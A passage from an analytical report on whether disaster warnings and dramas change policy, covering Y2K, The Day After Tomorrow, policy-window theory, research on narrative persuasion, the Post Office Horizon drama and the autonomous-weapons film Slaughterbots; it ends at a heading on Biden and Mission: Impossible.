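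Tests could not show how long repairs would take after a failure, which depended partly on how many systems failed together. If 1 percent of a bank's 50,000 programs failed in the same month and its staff could repair 20 a week, the last customers would wait almost six months. A small firm with one faulty accounting package could call the supplier and wait a few days. Fix on failure also requires somebody to notice the failure, which took more than four months in Sheffield.

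### The comparison nobody made

To settle the argument, researchers would have needed to compare similar organisations that had prepared to different degrees, such as schools in neighbouring districts or banks in Italy and Britain. They would also have needed to record every fault, how long it lasted and what it cost. A large company could have run its own experiment by leaving a random sample of its unimportant systems unrepaired and counting the failures. If fixing those systems in January had cost less than repairing the others in advance, Quiggin would have been right about systems of that kind.

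Nobody seems to have done this on any useful scale. Australia's official account of a programme costing an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages and included no cost-benefit analysis. The final report of the President's Council was about 30 pages, mostly on the Council's own activities. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary, but it relied on testimony given before the date change about how bad things might be.

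The committee's list allows one rough comparison. Surveys found computer failures at about 5 percent of private firms in Britain, while more than 15 percent of small businesses in France reported malfunctions. If France prepared less than Britain, this would suggest that preparation prevented many minor faults. But the surveys covered different kinds of firms and may have asked different questions. Both economies carried on normally despite the failures.

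### Liability and blame

Quiggin attributes the spending to the incentives of the people who approved it. Suppose that waiting would save a company $1 million in repairs but carry a 2 percent chance of a failure costing $10 million. The expected loss is $200,000, so on average the company gains $800,000 by waiting. But a manager who waits gets little credit if nothing fails and may lose his job if something does. A manager who pays for every repair is safe either way, because he can say that the repairs worked.

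Outsiders added to the pressure. Thomas (2017) recalls in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that auditors questioned whether they could approve the accounts of companies that might collapse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, told public companies to disclose their Y2K risks. Lawyers were preparing for a wave of lawsuits. However, an engineer writing for a society of technology lawyers, in SCL's *Y2K* (1999), complained that much of the lawyers' discussion rested on false technical premises.

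Quiggin thinks fear of lawsuits explains why English-speaking countries spent so much. That fear was probably important in the United States, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sweden ranked first on the spending index and has no comparable tradition of suing for damages. Some analysts also thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Fear of being blamed inside an organisation could help explain spending in these countries too, since such blame works in much the same way everywhere.

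These pressures did not depend on frightening coverage. An auditor only needed to know that the fault was real, and the trade press had been explaining it since 1993. The coverage probably made waiting harder to defend, because every potential juror had heard of the problem. It may also have prompted organisations to begin repairs. Rob England, who promoted Y2K work for a software company, told Columbia Engineering that "organizations needed panicking" because few did much until the last couple of years. Without the stories of collapse, large organisations would very likely have repaired their main systems anyway, and perhaps spent less on checking harmless equipment.

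### When the prevention paradox is a fair defence

People who worked on Y2K often complain that they got no thanks because they succeeded. This is an example of the prevention paradox, in which a heeded warning can look false because the action it prompted stopped the harm. (Epidemiologists also use the term for a measure that helps a population a great deal but each person in it very little.) Farhad Manjoo, a technology columnist, told On the Media that an averted disaster leaves "no record that it was an actual problem".

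In many cases there was a record of the danger before January. The grocery company's purchasing system had failed in a test, and its programmers repaired it. When it worked in January, they could fairly say that they had prevented a failure, because the test had shown the danger independently of the outcome. Microwave ovens also worked on 1 January, but nobody can credit repairs for that, because the ovens didn't use the year to operate.

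The defence is least convincing when no outcome could have counted against the warning. If computers had failed, the warning would have been right. When repaired computers kept working, defenders credited the repairs. When unrepaired computers also kept working, some defenders said that other people's repairs had protected them. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence, such as a list of the corrections those computers had received.

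A forecaster can avoid this problem by saying in advance what will happen to those who ignore the warning. Paul Ehrlich could not have used the prevention paradox to defend *The Population Bomb*, because he had predicted famine whatever anyone did. In 1999 some governments implicitly forecast trouble for the unprepared when they advised their citizens not to travel to countries that had done little about Y2K. The United States and Australia also planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some of these countries, and partly did so. The unprepared countries had very little trouble, so this part of the alarm was wrong.

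## What did The Day After Tomorrow get wrong, and what did its viewers take from it?

*The Day After Tomorrow* took a real danger, that global warming could shut down a major Atlantic current, and showed it happening in days instead of decades. After seeing the film, viewers in the United States and Britain were somewhat more worried about climate change, but viewers in Britain and Germany thought climate change was less likely. The film probably shifted overall American opinion by about one percentage point at most, and the evidence doesn't support the most obvious claims that it affected policy.

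### The current and the film's ice age

Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic. Around Greenland and Norway it loses heat to the air, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south in the deep ocean. Oceanographers call this loop the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC. It moves about 17 million cubic metres of water a second, more than ten times the flow of all the world's rivers, and it helps keep north-western Europe mild.

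Fresh water from rain or melting ice can weaken the AMOC. In cold seawater, losing one gram of salt per kilogram lowers the density about as much as 7°C of warming would, so a fresher surface may be too light to sink even in winter. A slower current then brings less salt north, which makes the surface fresher still. Past some point, the circulation might keep weakening even if no more ice melted. Something like this probably happened about 12,900 years ago, when the North Atlantic region cooled sharply within a couple of centuries at most and stayed cold for more than a thousand years.

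In the film, climate scientist Jack Hall warns a conference in New Delhi that the North Atlantic current could fail again in a hundred or a thousand years. His forecast is fairly sensible, but the current fails almost at once. A wave floods Manhattan, giant storms cover the northern continents, and survivors flee to Mexico from a new ice age.

Ice sheets can't grow as fast as they do in the film. Even if a metre of ice built up every year and none melted, a sheet one kilometre thick would take a thousand years to form. The physics of the storms is worse. They pull down air from high in the atmosphere, supposedly so quickly that it has no time to warm, and people freeze where they stand. But sinking air warms by about 10°C per kilometre, however fast it falls, because the rising pressure compresses it. Air at −50°C from a height of 10 kilometres would reach the ground at nearly 50°C.

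*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), a German study of the film's audience, also assessed the film's claims individually. It rated more extreme weather as very probable and a shutdown of the current as contested but possible. It rejected the Manhattan wave and the sudden temperature drops as false, but judged the film's picture of a US government sceptical of climate science to be true.

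### How likely is a collapse?

In 2004, the year the film came out, several experts declined to estimate the odds of a shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation because the science was too uncertain, according to *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006). A critique on the blog ClimateSight, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2012), called a complete shutdown this century "extremely unlikely" and predicted that any resulting cooling would offset only some of the warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

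The danger now looks greater than it did in 2012, though researchers disagree about how much greater. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea temperatures that the Atlantic circulation would most likely collapse around the middle of this century. Critics doubted that the data could support such a precise date. In February 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that the circulation weakened but never fully collapsed in 34 climate models, even under extreme warming or a large influx of fresh water. They attributed this to winds over the Southern Ocean, which kept drawing deep water to the surface.

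Six months later, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued past 2100. The circulation shut down in 70 percent of those with high emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions. These percentages are shares of a fairly small number of model runs, so they aren't probabilities. The two 2025 studies conflict less than they seem to, because in the second the decline begins this century but usually ends in the next. A shutdown that takes 50 to 100 years is still several thousand times slower than the film's.

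A collapse of the circulation could have severe consequences even without an ice age. René van Westen and Michiel Baatsen simulated a world about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation in which the circulation had collapsed. In their simulation, London had a winter cold spell of almost −20°C about once a decade. If that is right, the ClimateSight critique was too reassuring about winters in north-western Europe, although most of the world would still be warmer.

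### Before and after the film

The British and German studies mostly questioned the same people before and after they saw the film. Lowe and colleagues approached people in the foyer of a Norwich cinema in early June 2004, and 301 completed both questionnaires. Reusswig and colleagues matched 1,118 pairs of questionnaires from six German cities.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norwich: concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.39 |
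| Norwich: likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's lifetime (1 to 8) | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| Germany: climate change is "very probable" | 42% | 26% |
| Germany: it is extremely dangerous for humanity | 56% | 56% |
| Germany: it is extremely dangerous for Germany | 22% | 32% |
| Germany: people can still hold it back, at least partly | 45% | 55% |

Concern rose slightly among viewers in Norwich. About 26 percent became more concerned, 12 percent became less concerned and the rest didn't change. Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film doesn't mention, so it may have caused a general unease about the environment.

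The fall in perceived likelihood is more surprising, because seeing a disaster vividly depicted usually makes it seem more probable. Most of the Germans who changed their minds moved only from "very probable" to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose from 9 to 11 percent. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that people had expected slow warming, saw a sudden freeze, and extended their doubts about the freeze to climate change in general. They call this explanation speculative. Some viewers may also have taken "climate change" in the question to mean the freeze they had just seen.

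After seeing the film, German viewers thought climate change was less likely but more dangerous to their own country. This suggests that viewers didn't confuse likelihood with severity, at least not in a simple way. The Germans also became more hopeful about preventing climate change, although the film begins when prevention is almost too late.

In a second British study, Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge questioned some people before they saw the film and others afterwards. The blog post *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that those who had seen it wanted to give more of an imaginary $1,000 to reducing greenhouse gases, but understood the science less well. Balmford's group concluded that the film had raised concern "at the price of reducing public understanding".

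### Who went, and how long it lasted

People already worried about the climate may have been more likely to buy a ticket. The Norwich and German teams measured changes in the same people, so this can't explain their results, but it may limit how far the results apply to everyone else. In Norwich only 5 percent said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, while 74 percent had liked the trailer. In Germany 36 percent gave interest in the climate as a reason. The German interviewers said they were from a climate institute, whereas the Norwich team deliberately named only its university, so some German viewers may have given the answer they thought the interviewers wanted.

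Straight after the film, 44 percent of viewers in Norwich said they would try to do more about climate change than they already did, though under 3 percent planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, Lowe and colleagues met eleven of the viewers and found that their sense of urgency had faded. One man was recycling more, which does little for the climate. Another complained that nobody had told him "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

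The doubts may have lasted longer. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of their viewers about four weeks later and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. Of these, 48 had called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it and 33 on the telephone. If the film had only changed how people read the question, more of them would probably have returned to their first answer. But this was a small group of volunteers, and the German study had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen the film.

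In *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) reviewed five studies of audiences for *The Day After Tomorrow*, including a Japanese one, and found that none had checked what viewers actually did. Howell's own study followed viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 film that mixes documentary with a story set in a ruined future. Immediately after the film, they felt more motivated and more able to act, but 10 to 14 weeks later they no longer did.

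### The effect on American opinion

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed national samples of Americans a week before the film's release and three weeks after it. According to the abstract of the original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the second survey included extra viewers so that he could compare them with everyone else. In a later account, *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83 percent of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72 percent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream, an idea that scientists took seriously, or bring a new ice age, which scientists did not take seriously.

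Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale. Period." The figures support something more modest. About 10 percent of the population saw the film, and the gap in concern was 11 percentage points:

0.10 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points

This assumes the film caused the whole gap. Leiserowitz found effects after adjusting for demographic and political differences, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate. If half the gap existed before the film came out, the national effect was about half a point.

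The calculation leaves out people who saw the film later on DVD and any effect on people who only heard about it. That indirect effect could matter, as it did with *The Day After*. *The Long Melt* (2015) repeats Leiserowitz's finding that the film received more than ten times the news coverage of the IPCC's 2001 report. But national polls show little sign of a large indirect effect. In Gallup polls, 51 percent of Americans in March 2003 and 54 percent in March 2005 thought the effects of global warming had already begun. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone could produce that difference. The share who worried "a great deal" rose from 28 percent in 2003 to 36 percent in 2006, but Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005, could have contributed to that rise.

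### Did the inaccuracy matter?

Some scientists feared that such an absurd film would persuade people that climate change was a fantasy. The German results give this fear limited support. Only 10 percent of viewers dismissed the film as pure fiction, while 79 percent thought it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. About a third of those who called it fiction thought climate change improbable, compared with 9 percent of the others. The film may have caused their doubt, but people who already doubted climate change would also have been quicker to dismiss the film.

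Other viewers believed too much of it. In Germany, 11 percent said the film simply showed what climate science had found. Norwich viewers rated the likelihood of sudden climate change like that in the film at 4.3, near the middle of a scale from 1 (impossible) to 8 (certain).

The film raised concern despite its errors, but they probably did more harm to what people learned, because viewers couldn't tell which parts to believe. Nine in ten German viewers said they had learned at least something new. When asked for an example, 19 percent mentioned the ocean's role in the climate, which is real and was new to many, and 15 percent mentioned rapid cooling or an ice age. A short statement at the end giving the real timescale might have helped viewers tell the science from the exaggeration without weakening the drama much.

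### Scientists, campaigners and policy

Many scientists and campaigners used the film despite its errors. Michael Molitor, its main science consultant, predicted that it could do more good than "all the scientific work and all the U.S. Congressional testimonies put together". According to People and Planet, Al Gore held a teleconference with the Harvard climate scientist Dan Schrag, who said the film exaggerated the timescale but the phenomenon was real. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, planned to offer test drives of hybrid cars at cinemas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Disaster Movie About Global Warming Prompts Flurry of Nonprofit Promotions* (2004). Some premieres had voter registration tables, according to Svoboda's *The Enduring Influence Of “The Day After Tomorrow,” 20 Years Later* (2024).

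The public's curiosity was brief. Hart and Leiserowitz (2009), in *Finding the Teachable Moment*, tracked visits to six websites about global warming and found higher traffic from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two research institutes launched their pages only when the film opened, so they missed the first week of extra interest.

The film's supporters saw little change in federal policy. In October 2003, the Senate had voted 55 to 43 against a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In June 2005, a year after the film, it voted 60 to 38 against a revised version, partly because the bill had lost some supporters by adding subsidies for nuclear power. President Bush, whose administration the film mocked, won re-election in November 2004 and kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' emissions.

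Several developments that might be credited to the film were already under way when it opened. Russia's ratification brought the Kyoto Protocol into force in early 2005, but a week before the film's release President Putin had promised to speed up ratification, in connection with Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization. British and American scientists began continuous measurements of the Atlantic circulation in spring 2004, before the release, as part of a British programme that dated from 2001. In 2003, the Pentagon had commissioned its own scenario of an abrupt climate shift.

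In 2025 Iceland's government declared a possible collapse of the circulation a national security risk, and its climate minister pointed to recent research. The film may have made the idea easier to explain. *From spectacle to disaster scenario* (Alli, Corry and Ivanovic, 2025) finds that the film still helps people imagine what a collapse would do. But Iceland's climate and fisheries depend on the circulation, so the government would very likely have acted on the research without the film.

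## Do catastrophe dramas cause policy change or arrive when it is already under way?

Catastrophe dramas mostly arrive when change is already under way, though the best evidence suggests they can bring a decision forward. The clearest example is *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a British television series from January 2024. Six days after the final episode, the government promised a law that an advisory board had requested before the broadcast. But the series was about a scandal that had already happened, so it is a weaker guide to the effect of stories that warn of future disasters.

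### Two accounts of influence

On one account, stories change what people treat as possible. A president may know the casualty estimates for a nuclear war and still not take the prospect seriously until he watches a film about it. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual theory of why stories persuade: people choose to watch entertainment when they would avoid a lecture, and they argue back less while absorbed in a plot.

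The other account is that a story succeeds when a movement, a remedy and political will already exist, and then gets credit for other people's work. Overpeck takes roughly this view of *The Day After*, concluding that the nuclear debate shaped the film rather than the other way round. He describes two families who appeared on the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to make Americans disarm, while the Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, thought it would shake complacent people into action. Neither family could name a scene that supported its view.

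The two accounts overlap, since a story might supply the political will that a movement lacks. The second account, that change was already under way, is also a little too easy to defend. People propose so many policies that a patient historian can find an earlier proposal for almost anything a government does, but that doesn't show that the policy was about to happen.

### Policy windows and focusing events

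The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of policy windows in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described problems, solutions and politics as three largely independent streams. Politics includes elections, interest groups and what officials take to be the national mood. A policy window opens when the three streams come together.

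A policy solution usually has to exist before a problem gets attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a response from scratch, and that most opportunities for policy change pass unused. Kingdon called people who promote an idea and wait for such an opportunity "policy entrepreneurs". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes some of them as visible, such as lobbyists, and others as hidden, such as academics and analysts. Willis Ware, who advised both the Pentagon and the writers of *WarGames*, was one of the hidden ones.

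Kingdon thought that problems often need a push from a "focusing event", which could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policy maker's personal experience. A drama could be a symbol, though for a president who watches it at Camp David it might work more like a personal experience. But Kingdon did not expect symbols to achieve much alone. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medical technology. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) quotes him calling such symbols "reinforcement for something already taking place".

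Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, would drop symbols and personal experiences from the definition of a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his version, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and rare, and either causes harm or shows that harm is possible. It affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. An oil spill fits this definition well, but a television film fits it badly because the network advertises it for weeks and both sides can prepare their replies.

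Even real disasters often fail to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which get a lot of attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because each side promotes its own version of the problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up oil spills, while Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and opinion was already polarised.

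Both theories imply that a drama will have the most effect when a worked-out proposal already exists and its opponents are weak. Kingdon's theory implies that any effect will come quickly, before attention moves on. Birkland's implies that dramas will usually have less effect than disasters. He originally looked for an event's effects within two years, though he accepts that some take longer. The computer security directive that people trace to *WarGames* falls within that period, but Reagan signed the INF Treaty four years after he saw *The Day After*.

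None of the famous catastrophe dramas has clearly produced a new policy that nobody had seriously promoted beforehand. Some probably would have if stories could change what governments regard as possible without help from a movement. This is only moderate support for Kingdon and Birkland, since their theories are easier to apply after the fact. Birkland calls his own "entirely retrodictive" because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until it has done so.

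### How much fiction persuades people

Rahmani and colleagues combined 77 experiments on film, television and radio dramas, with more than 24,000 participants. On average, people who saw or heard a story ended up 0.24 standard deviations closer to its message than people given nothing or something unrelated. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person in the story group would agree with the message more strongly than about 59 percent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected if stories had no effect.

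The effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, which are closer to ordinary viewing, and the field estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Earlier reviews also differ. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found correlations of 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes, so exposure to a story accounted for about 3 or 4 percent of the variation between people. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found a correlation of 0.063, or less than half a percent of the variation.

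It is less clear that stories persuade better than plain argument. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found that a single story had a larger effect than a non-narrative message on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and later, but not on beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference and suggest that the main advantage of stories may be the size and variety of their audiences. That seems right for *The Day After*, which reached about 100 million people, more than any government report on nuclear weapons.

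Some effects last. In Rahmani and colleagues' review, the average effect was 0.27 immediately and 0.20 after a delay, but the two figures come from different studies. Almost all the studies that measured both short- and long-term effects found a decline. One of the exceptions is worrying for inaccurate films. *Stories in Action*, a review, describes an experiment in which people read a fictional kidnapping story containing false statements. Some came to doubt things they had correctly believed, and they were more certain of their changed beliefs two weeks later.

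Most of this research concerns health or prejudice, so it may not apply well to catastrophes. Fiction about threats can also fail to persuade, as Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) found in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, a study of conspiracy-themed television. Only four of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed measured how important people thought an issue was, and the average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This gap matters because perceived importance is what *The Day After* seems to have changed most.

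The closest match is a study of *Madam Secretary*, a CBS drama about an American secretary of state. In an episode from May 2018, a false warning of nuclear attack almost leads to a real war. In *Nightwatch*, Kim (2020) surveyed 180 regular viewers who watched the episode and 115 who had not yet seen it, both before and after the broadcast. Two questions tested whether they knew what "hair-trigger alert" means and whether a missile can be turned round after launch. Those who had watched improved slightly more, by about one extra correct answer for every six people, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The gain came only from the more liberal and anti-nuclear viewers.

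Kim found no significant change in attitudes to nuclear policy or in willingness to campaign. The estimated shift in attitudes was 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so a modest effect remains possible. People also chose whether to watch, and viewers differed from non-viewers in age and education. But the results look much like those for *The Day After* 35 years earlier.

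### Why a small shift may not reach policy

Suppose that half the public supports a treaty, and that a drama raises support among its viewers by 0.11 standard deviations, the estimate from field experiments. Support among viewers rises from 50 to about 54 percent. If one adult in five watches, national support rises by less than one percentage point, and part of that gain will then fade. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect even the initial rise.

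Even a larger shift in public opinion would have to change what legislators do to affect policy. The nuclear freeze, for example, failed in the Senate despite its popularity. A drama that mainly teaches or encourages existing supporters won't put much new pressure on legislators. They also need a specific proposal to vote on, and opponents can often wait until attention fades.

However, surveys of the public can't rule out influence on politicians. In Kingdon's account, the national mood is what officials believe the public wants, and officials can be wrong about that or notice a change before pollsters do. A government may act because ministers expect voters to be angry, even if the drama has changed few opinions.

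### Films that nobody credits

People remember *WarGames* and *The Day After* partly because governments did something afterwards. Suppose 100 disaster films each have a one in ten chance of being followed by a related policy change that the film did not cause. About ten will look influential, and journalists will write anniversary articles about those ten. To avoid this selection problem, researchers would also need to study dramas that were not followed by policy change, and policies adopted without a famous film, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to protect the ozone layer.

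*Testament*, Lynne Littman's film about a Californian town dying of radiation sickness, was released in cinemas in late 1983, at about the same time as *The Day After*. It was at least as bleak, and its star, Jane Alexander, received an Oscar nomination. Appearing before the INF Treaty is not good evidence that a film influenced it. By that standard *Testament* would also deserve some of the credit, and hardly anyone gives it any. Its audience was far smaller, and no famous story connects it with Reagan.

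*Threads*, which follows people in Sheffield through a nuclear attack and the years of hunger and cold after it, drew a large audience but didn't stop the British government's nuclear plans. Almost 7 million people watched when the BBC first showed it in September 1984, and many still remember it as the most frightening programme they ever saw. The government went on hosting American cruise missiles and buying Trident, its new submarine-launched nuclear system. Margaret Thatcher, who supported both, won another election in 1987. The INF Treaty later removed the cruise missiles, but that is weak evidence that *Threads* influenced policy.

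*Don't Look Up* (2021) is a satire about climate change in which politicians and journalists refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. Netflix subscribers watched about 360 million hours of it in its first 28 days, enough for 150 million complete viewings. Eight months after its release, the United States adopted its largest climate spending law, the Inflation Reduction Act. But the House of Representatives had already passed a bill with even more climate spending a month before the film came out. Senator Joe Manchin was the main cause of the delay that followed, and there is no sign that the film changed his mind.

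The selection problem may also hide some successes. Historians have searched Reagan's papers for traces of *The Day After*, but few people would search a government archive for the influence of a film that seems to have had none.

### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

From 1999, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because the Horizon accounting software showed shortfalls that often did not exist. Alan Bates, a former postmaster, led a group that sued the Post Office and won a crucial ruling in 2019. ITV broadcast a four-part drama about the postmasters from 1 to 4 January 2024, to an audience of about 10 million.

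The official response had begun years earlier. The government set up an inquiry in September 2020 and gave it the power to compel witnesses in June 2021 (Scottish Parliament, 2024). Appeal courts had overturned 91 convictions by September 2023, according to a letter from the Criminal Cases Review Commission (*Post Office convictions*, 2023). Payments under two compensation schemes had reached £124.7 million by the end of that year (Post Office, *Horizon compensation figures at year-end 2023*). Ministers had introduced a bill to fund more compensation in November 2023 (Westminster Brief, *Post Office (Horizon System) Compensation Act 2024*, 2024).

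The proposal to overturn all the Horizon convictions also came before the drama. Two academics and two parliamentarians made it in the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board's *Post Office Convictions* (2023), a letter of 14 December to Alex Chalk, the minister responsible for the courts. They argued that it was now the only "viable approach", according to the University of Exeter, where one of them taught.

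Events moved quickly after ITV showed the series. The House of Commons debated the scandal on 8 January. So many members turned up that Kevan Jones, an MP who had signed the December letter, remarked that "we need more TV dramas" (Post Office Scandal, *Political leaders respond to Post Office drama as matter is debated*). The next day Read (2024), the Post Office's chief executive, welcomed the "spur" that the drama had given to finding faster remedies (*Post Office Convictions & Compensation*). On 10 January the prime minister announced a law to quash the convictions (Chalk, 2024, *Post Office Convictions and Compensation*). The government also promised at least £75,000 upfront to members of Bates's group who had lost money but had no conviction (*Government to quash wrongful Post Office convictions*).

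The bill entered Parliament on 13 March 2024 (official notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, 2024) and became law for England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May (UK Parliament, *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, 2024).

The law saved a great deal of time. *Addressing the Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2024), a government letter to MPs, reported that 95 convictions had been overturned by 10 January. The courts had taken about three years to overturn those, and at that pace the rest would have taken roughly another 25 years. Progress was also slow because some postmasters could not face another legal case. The new law cleared people without requiring them to apply.

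The main rival explanation is the advisory board's letter, which came only 18 days before the first episode. The minister for the Post Office told MPs that the government had already "devised some options" for clearing people faster. He had an obvious reason to deny that a television programme had pushed ministers into acting, but he may have been telling the truth. Even so, the government had known about the scandal for years, and it is hard to believe that it acted that week by coincidence.

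The first account of influence fits this case fairly well. The Institute for Government's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* describes the law as unusual and controversial, since courts normally decide whether a conviction stands. In its *Report of tenth meeting* (2024), the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board accepted that the law would clear some guilty people and called this "the lesser of two evils". Ministers could have used either objection to justify a slower scheme. The drama probably made them more willing to accept a remedy that had seemed too radical.

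Without the drama, the government would probably have cleared most of the postmasters eventually, perhaps through quicker appeals. The inquiry was due to question senior Post Office figures that spring, which would have brought more publicity anyway. But Parliament probably would not have passed this law by May.

Stories about future catastrophes have a harder task than the Post Office drama did, and *The Day After* had none of that drama's advantages. A judge had already ruled against the Post Office's software, so nobody had to estimate how likely the harm was. The victims were real people who could appear on the news the same week. The remedy needed no agreement with a foreign government, and the main parties supported it.

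### The main cases compared

In the table, "under way before" refers to work that began before the story reached a large audience.

| Case | Under way before | Best link to a decision | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental-war stories | Hotline proposals from 1958 | Schelling's reading of *Red Alert* | Cuban missile crisis |
| *The Population Bomb* | India's sterilisation targets | Resemblance to India's later policy | Existing population-control movement |
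| *The China Syndrome* | Fall in reactor orders | None documented | Three Mile Island and high costs |
| *WarGames* | Pentagon computer security work | Reagan's question to Vessey | NSA's wish for a larger role |
| *The Day After* | Reagan's 1981 missile offer | Reagan's diary | Gorbachev's concessions |
| Nuclear winter | Congressional hearings in 1982 | Law requiring a Pentagon report | The scientific papers alone |
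| Y2K | Social Security repairs from 1989 | US laws of 1998 and 1999 | Faults found in testing |
| *The Day After Tomorrow* | Atlantic monitoring programme | None documented | Later climate research |
| *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | Court cases, inquiry and compensation | Law announced six days after the finale | Advisory board's December letter |

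## Have dramatized scenarios changed AI policy so far?

No dramatized scenario has clearly changed AI policy. Campaigners made *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about killer drones, to help win a treaty, but nine years later none exists. Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, but his staff had been working on the subject for months. Very few experiments have tested the effects of AI fiction, and most related experiments measured worry rather than support for a particular policy.

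### *Slaughterbots* and the Geneva talks

The film *Slaughterbots* begins with an executive showing an audience a drone that fits in his palm. The drone flies at a mannequin and fires a small explosive charge into the mannequin's forehead. News reports then show swarms of these drones killing politicians and students, and nobody knows who sent them. At the end, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warns that the technology already exists and that the time to act is running out. He presented the film at a UN meeting in Geneva on 13 November 2017, according to Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*.

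Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, made the film with the diplomats in mind. He told Crowder (2017) that American officials hated autonomous weapons being called "drones", because they didn't want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into the treaty talks. The makers considered 10 or 15 other names. Russell told Gizmodo that officials were still arguing about whether a machine could be "truly autonomous" while the technology for "scalable weapons of mass destruction" moved ahead.

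The meeting opened the first formal talks on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Amandeep Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the talks, answered complaints about slow progress by saying that robots "are not taking over the world", according to a press report reproduced by Old Dominion University (2017). Digital Trends quoted Russell as saying that the film showed the results of combining "technologies that we already have".

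The most detailed criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons. In *IEEE Spectrum* that December, he accepted that someone could build such a drone. But he doubted that governments would mass-produce them to kill civilians or that terrorists could obtain and launch thousands at once, and he thought some defence would probably work. In the war in Ukraine since then, cheap drones have killed very large numbers of soldiers, which fits Russell's warning about scale. But human pilots have flown most of them, and both armies hang nets over roads to stop them, which fits Scharre's point about defences.

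CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from Russell's own research centre, reports that the film drew vast media coverage. The talks still moved slowly. In 2019 governments endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. The Future of Life Institute released a sequel before the treaty's review conference in December 2021, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021). The conference agreed on little except more talks.

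The next review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what could become the basis of a treaty, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. It began with Russia disputing observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, a result Ziegler (2026) calls minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

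Support has grown a great deal since November 2017, when campaigners counted 22 governments in favour of a ban. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a binding agreement could restrict these weapons without banning them. The film may have contributed, but so may nine years of lobbying and the sight of drones in real wars. The convention also works by consensus, so Russia can block an agreement even if the film persuades most other governments.

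### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

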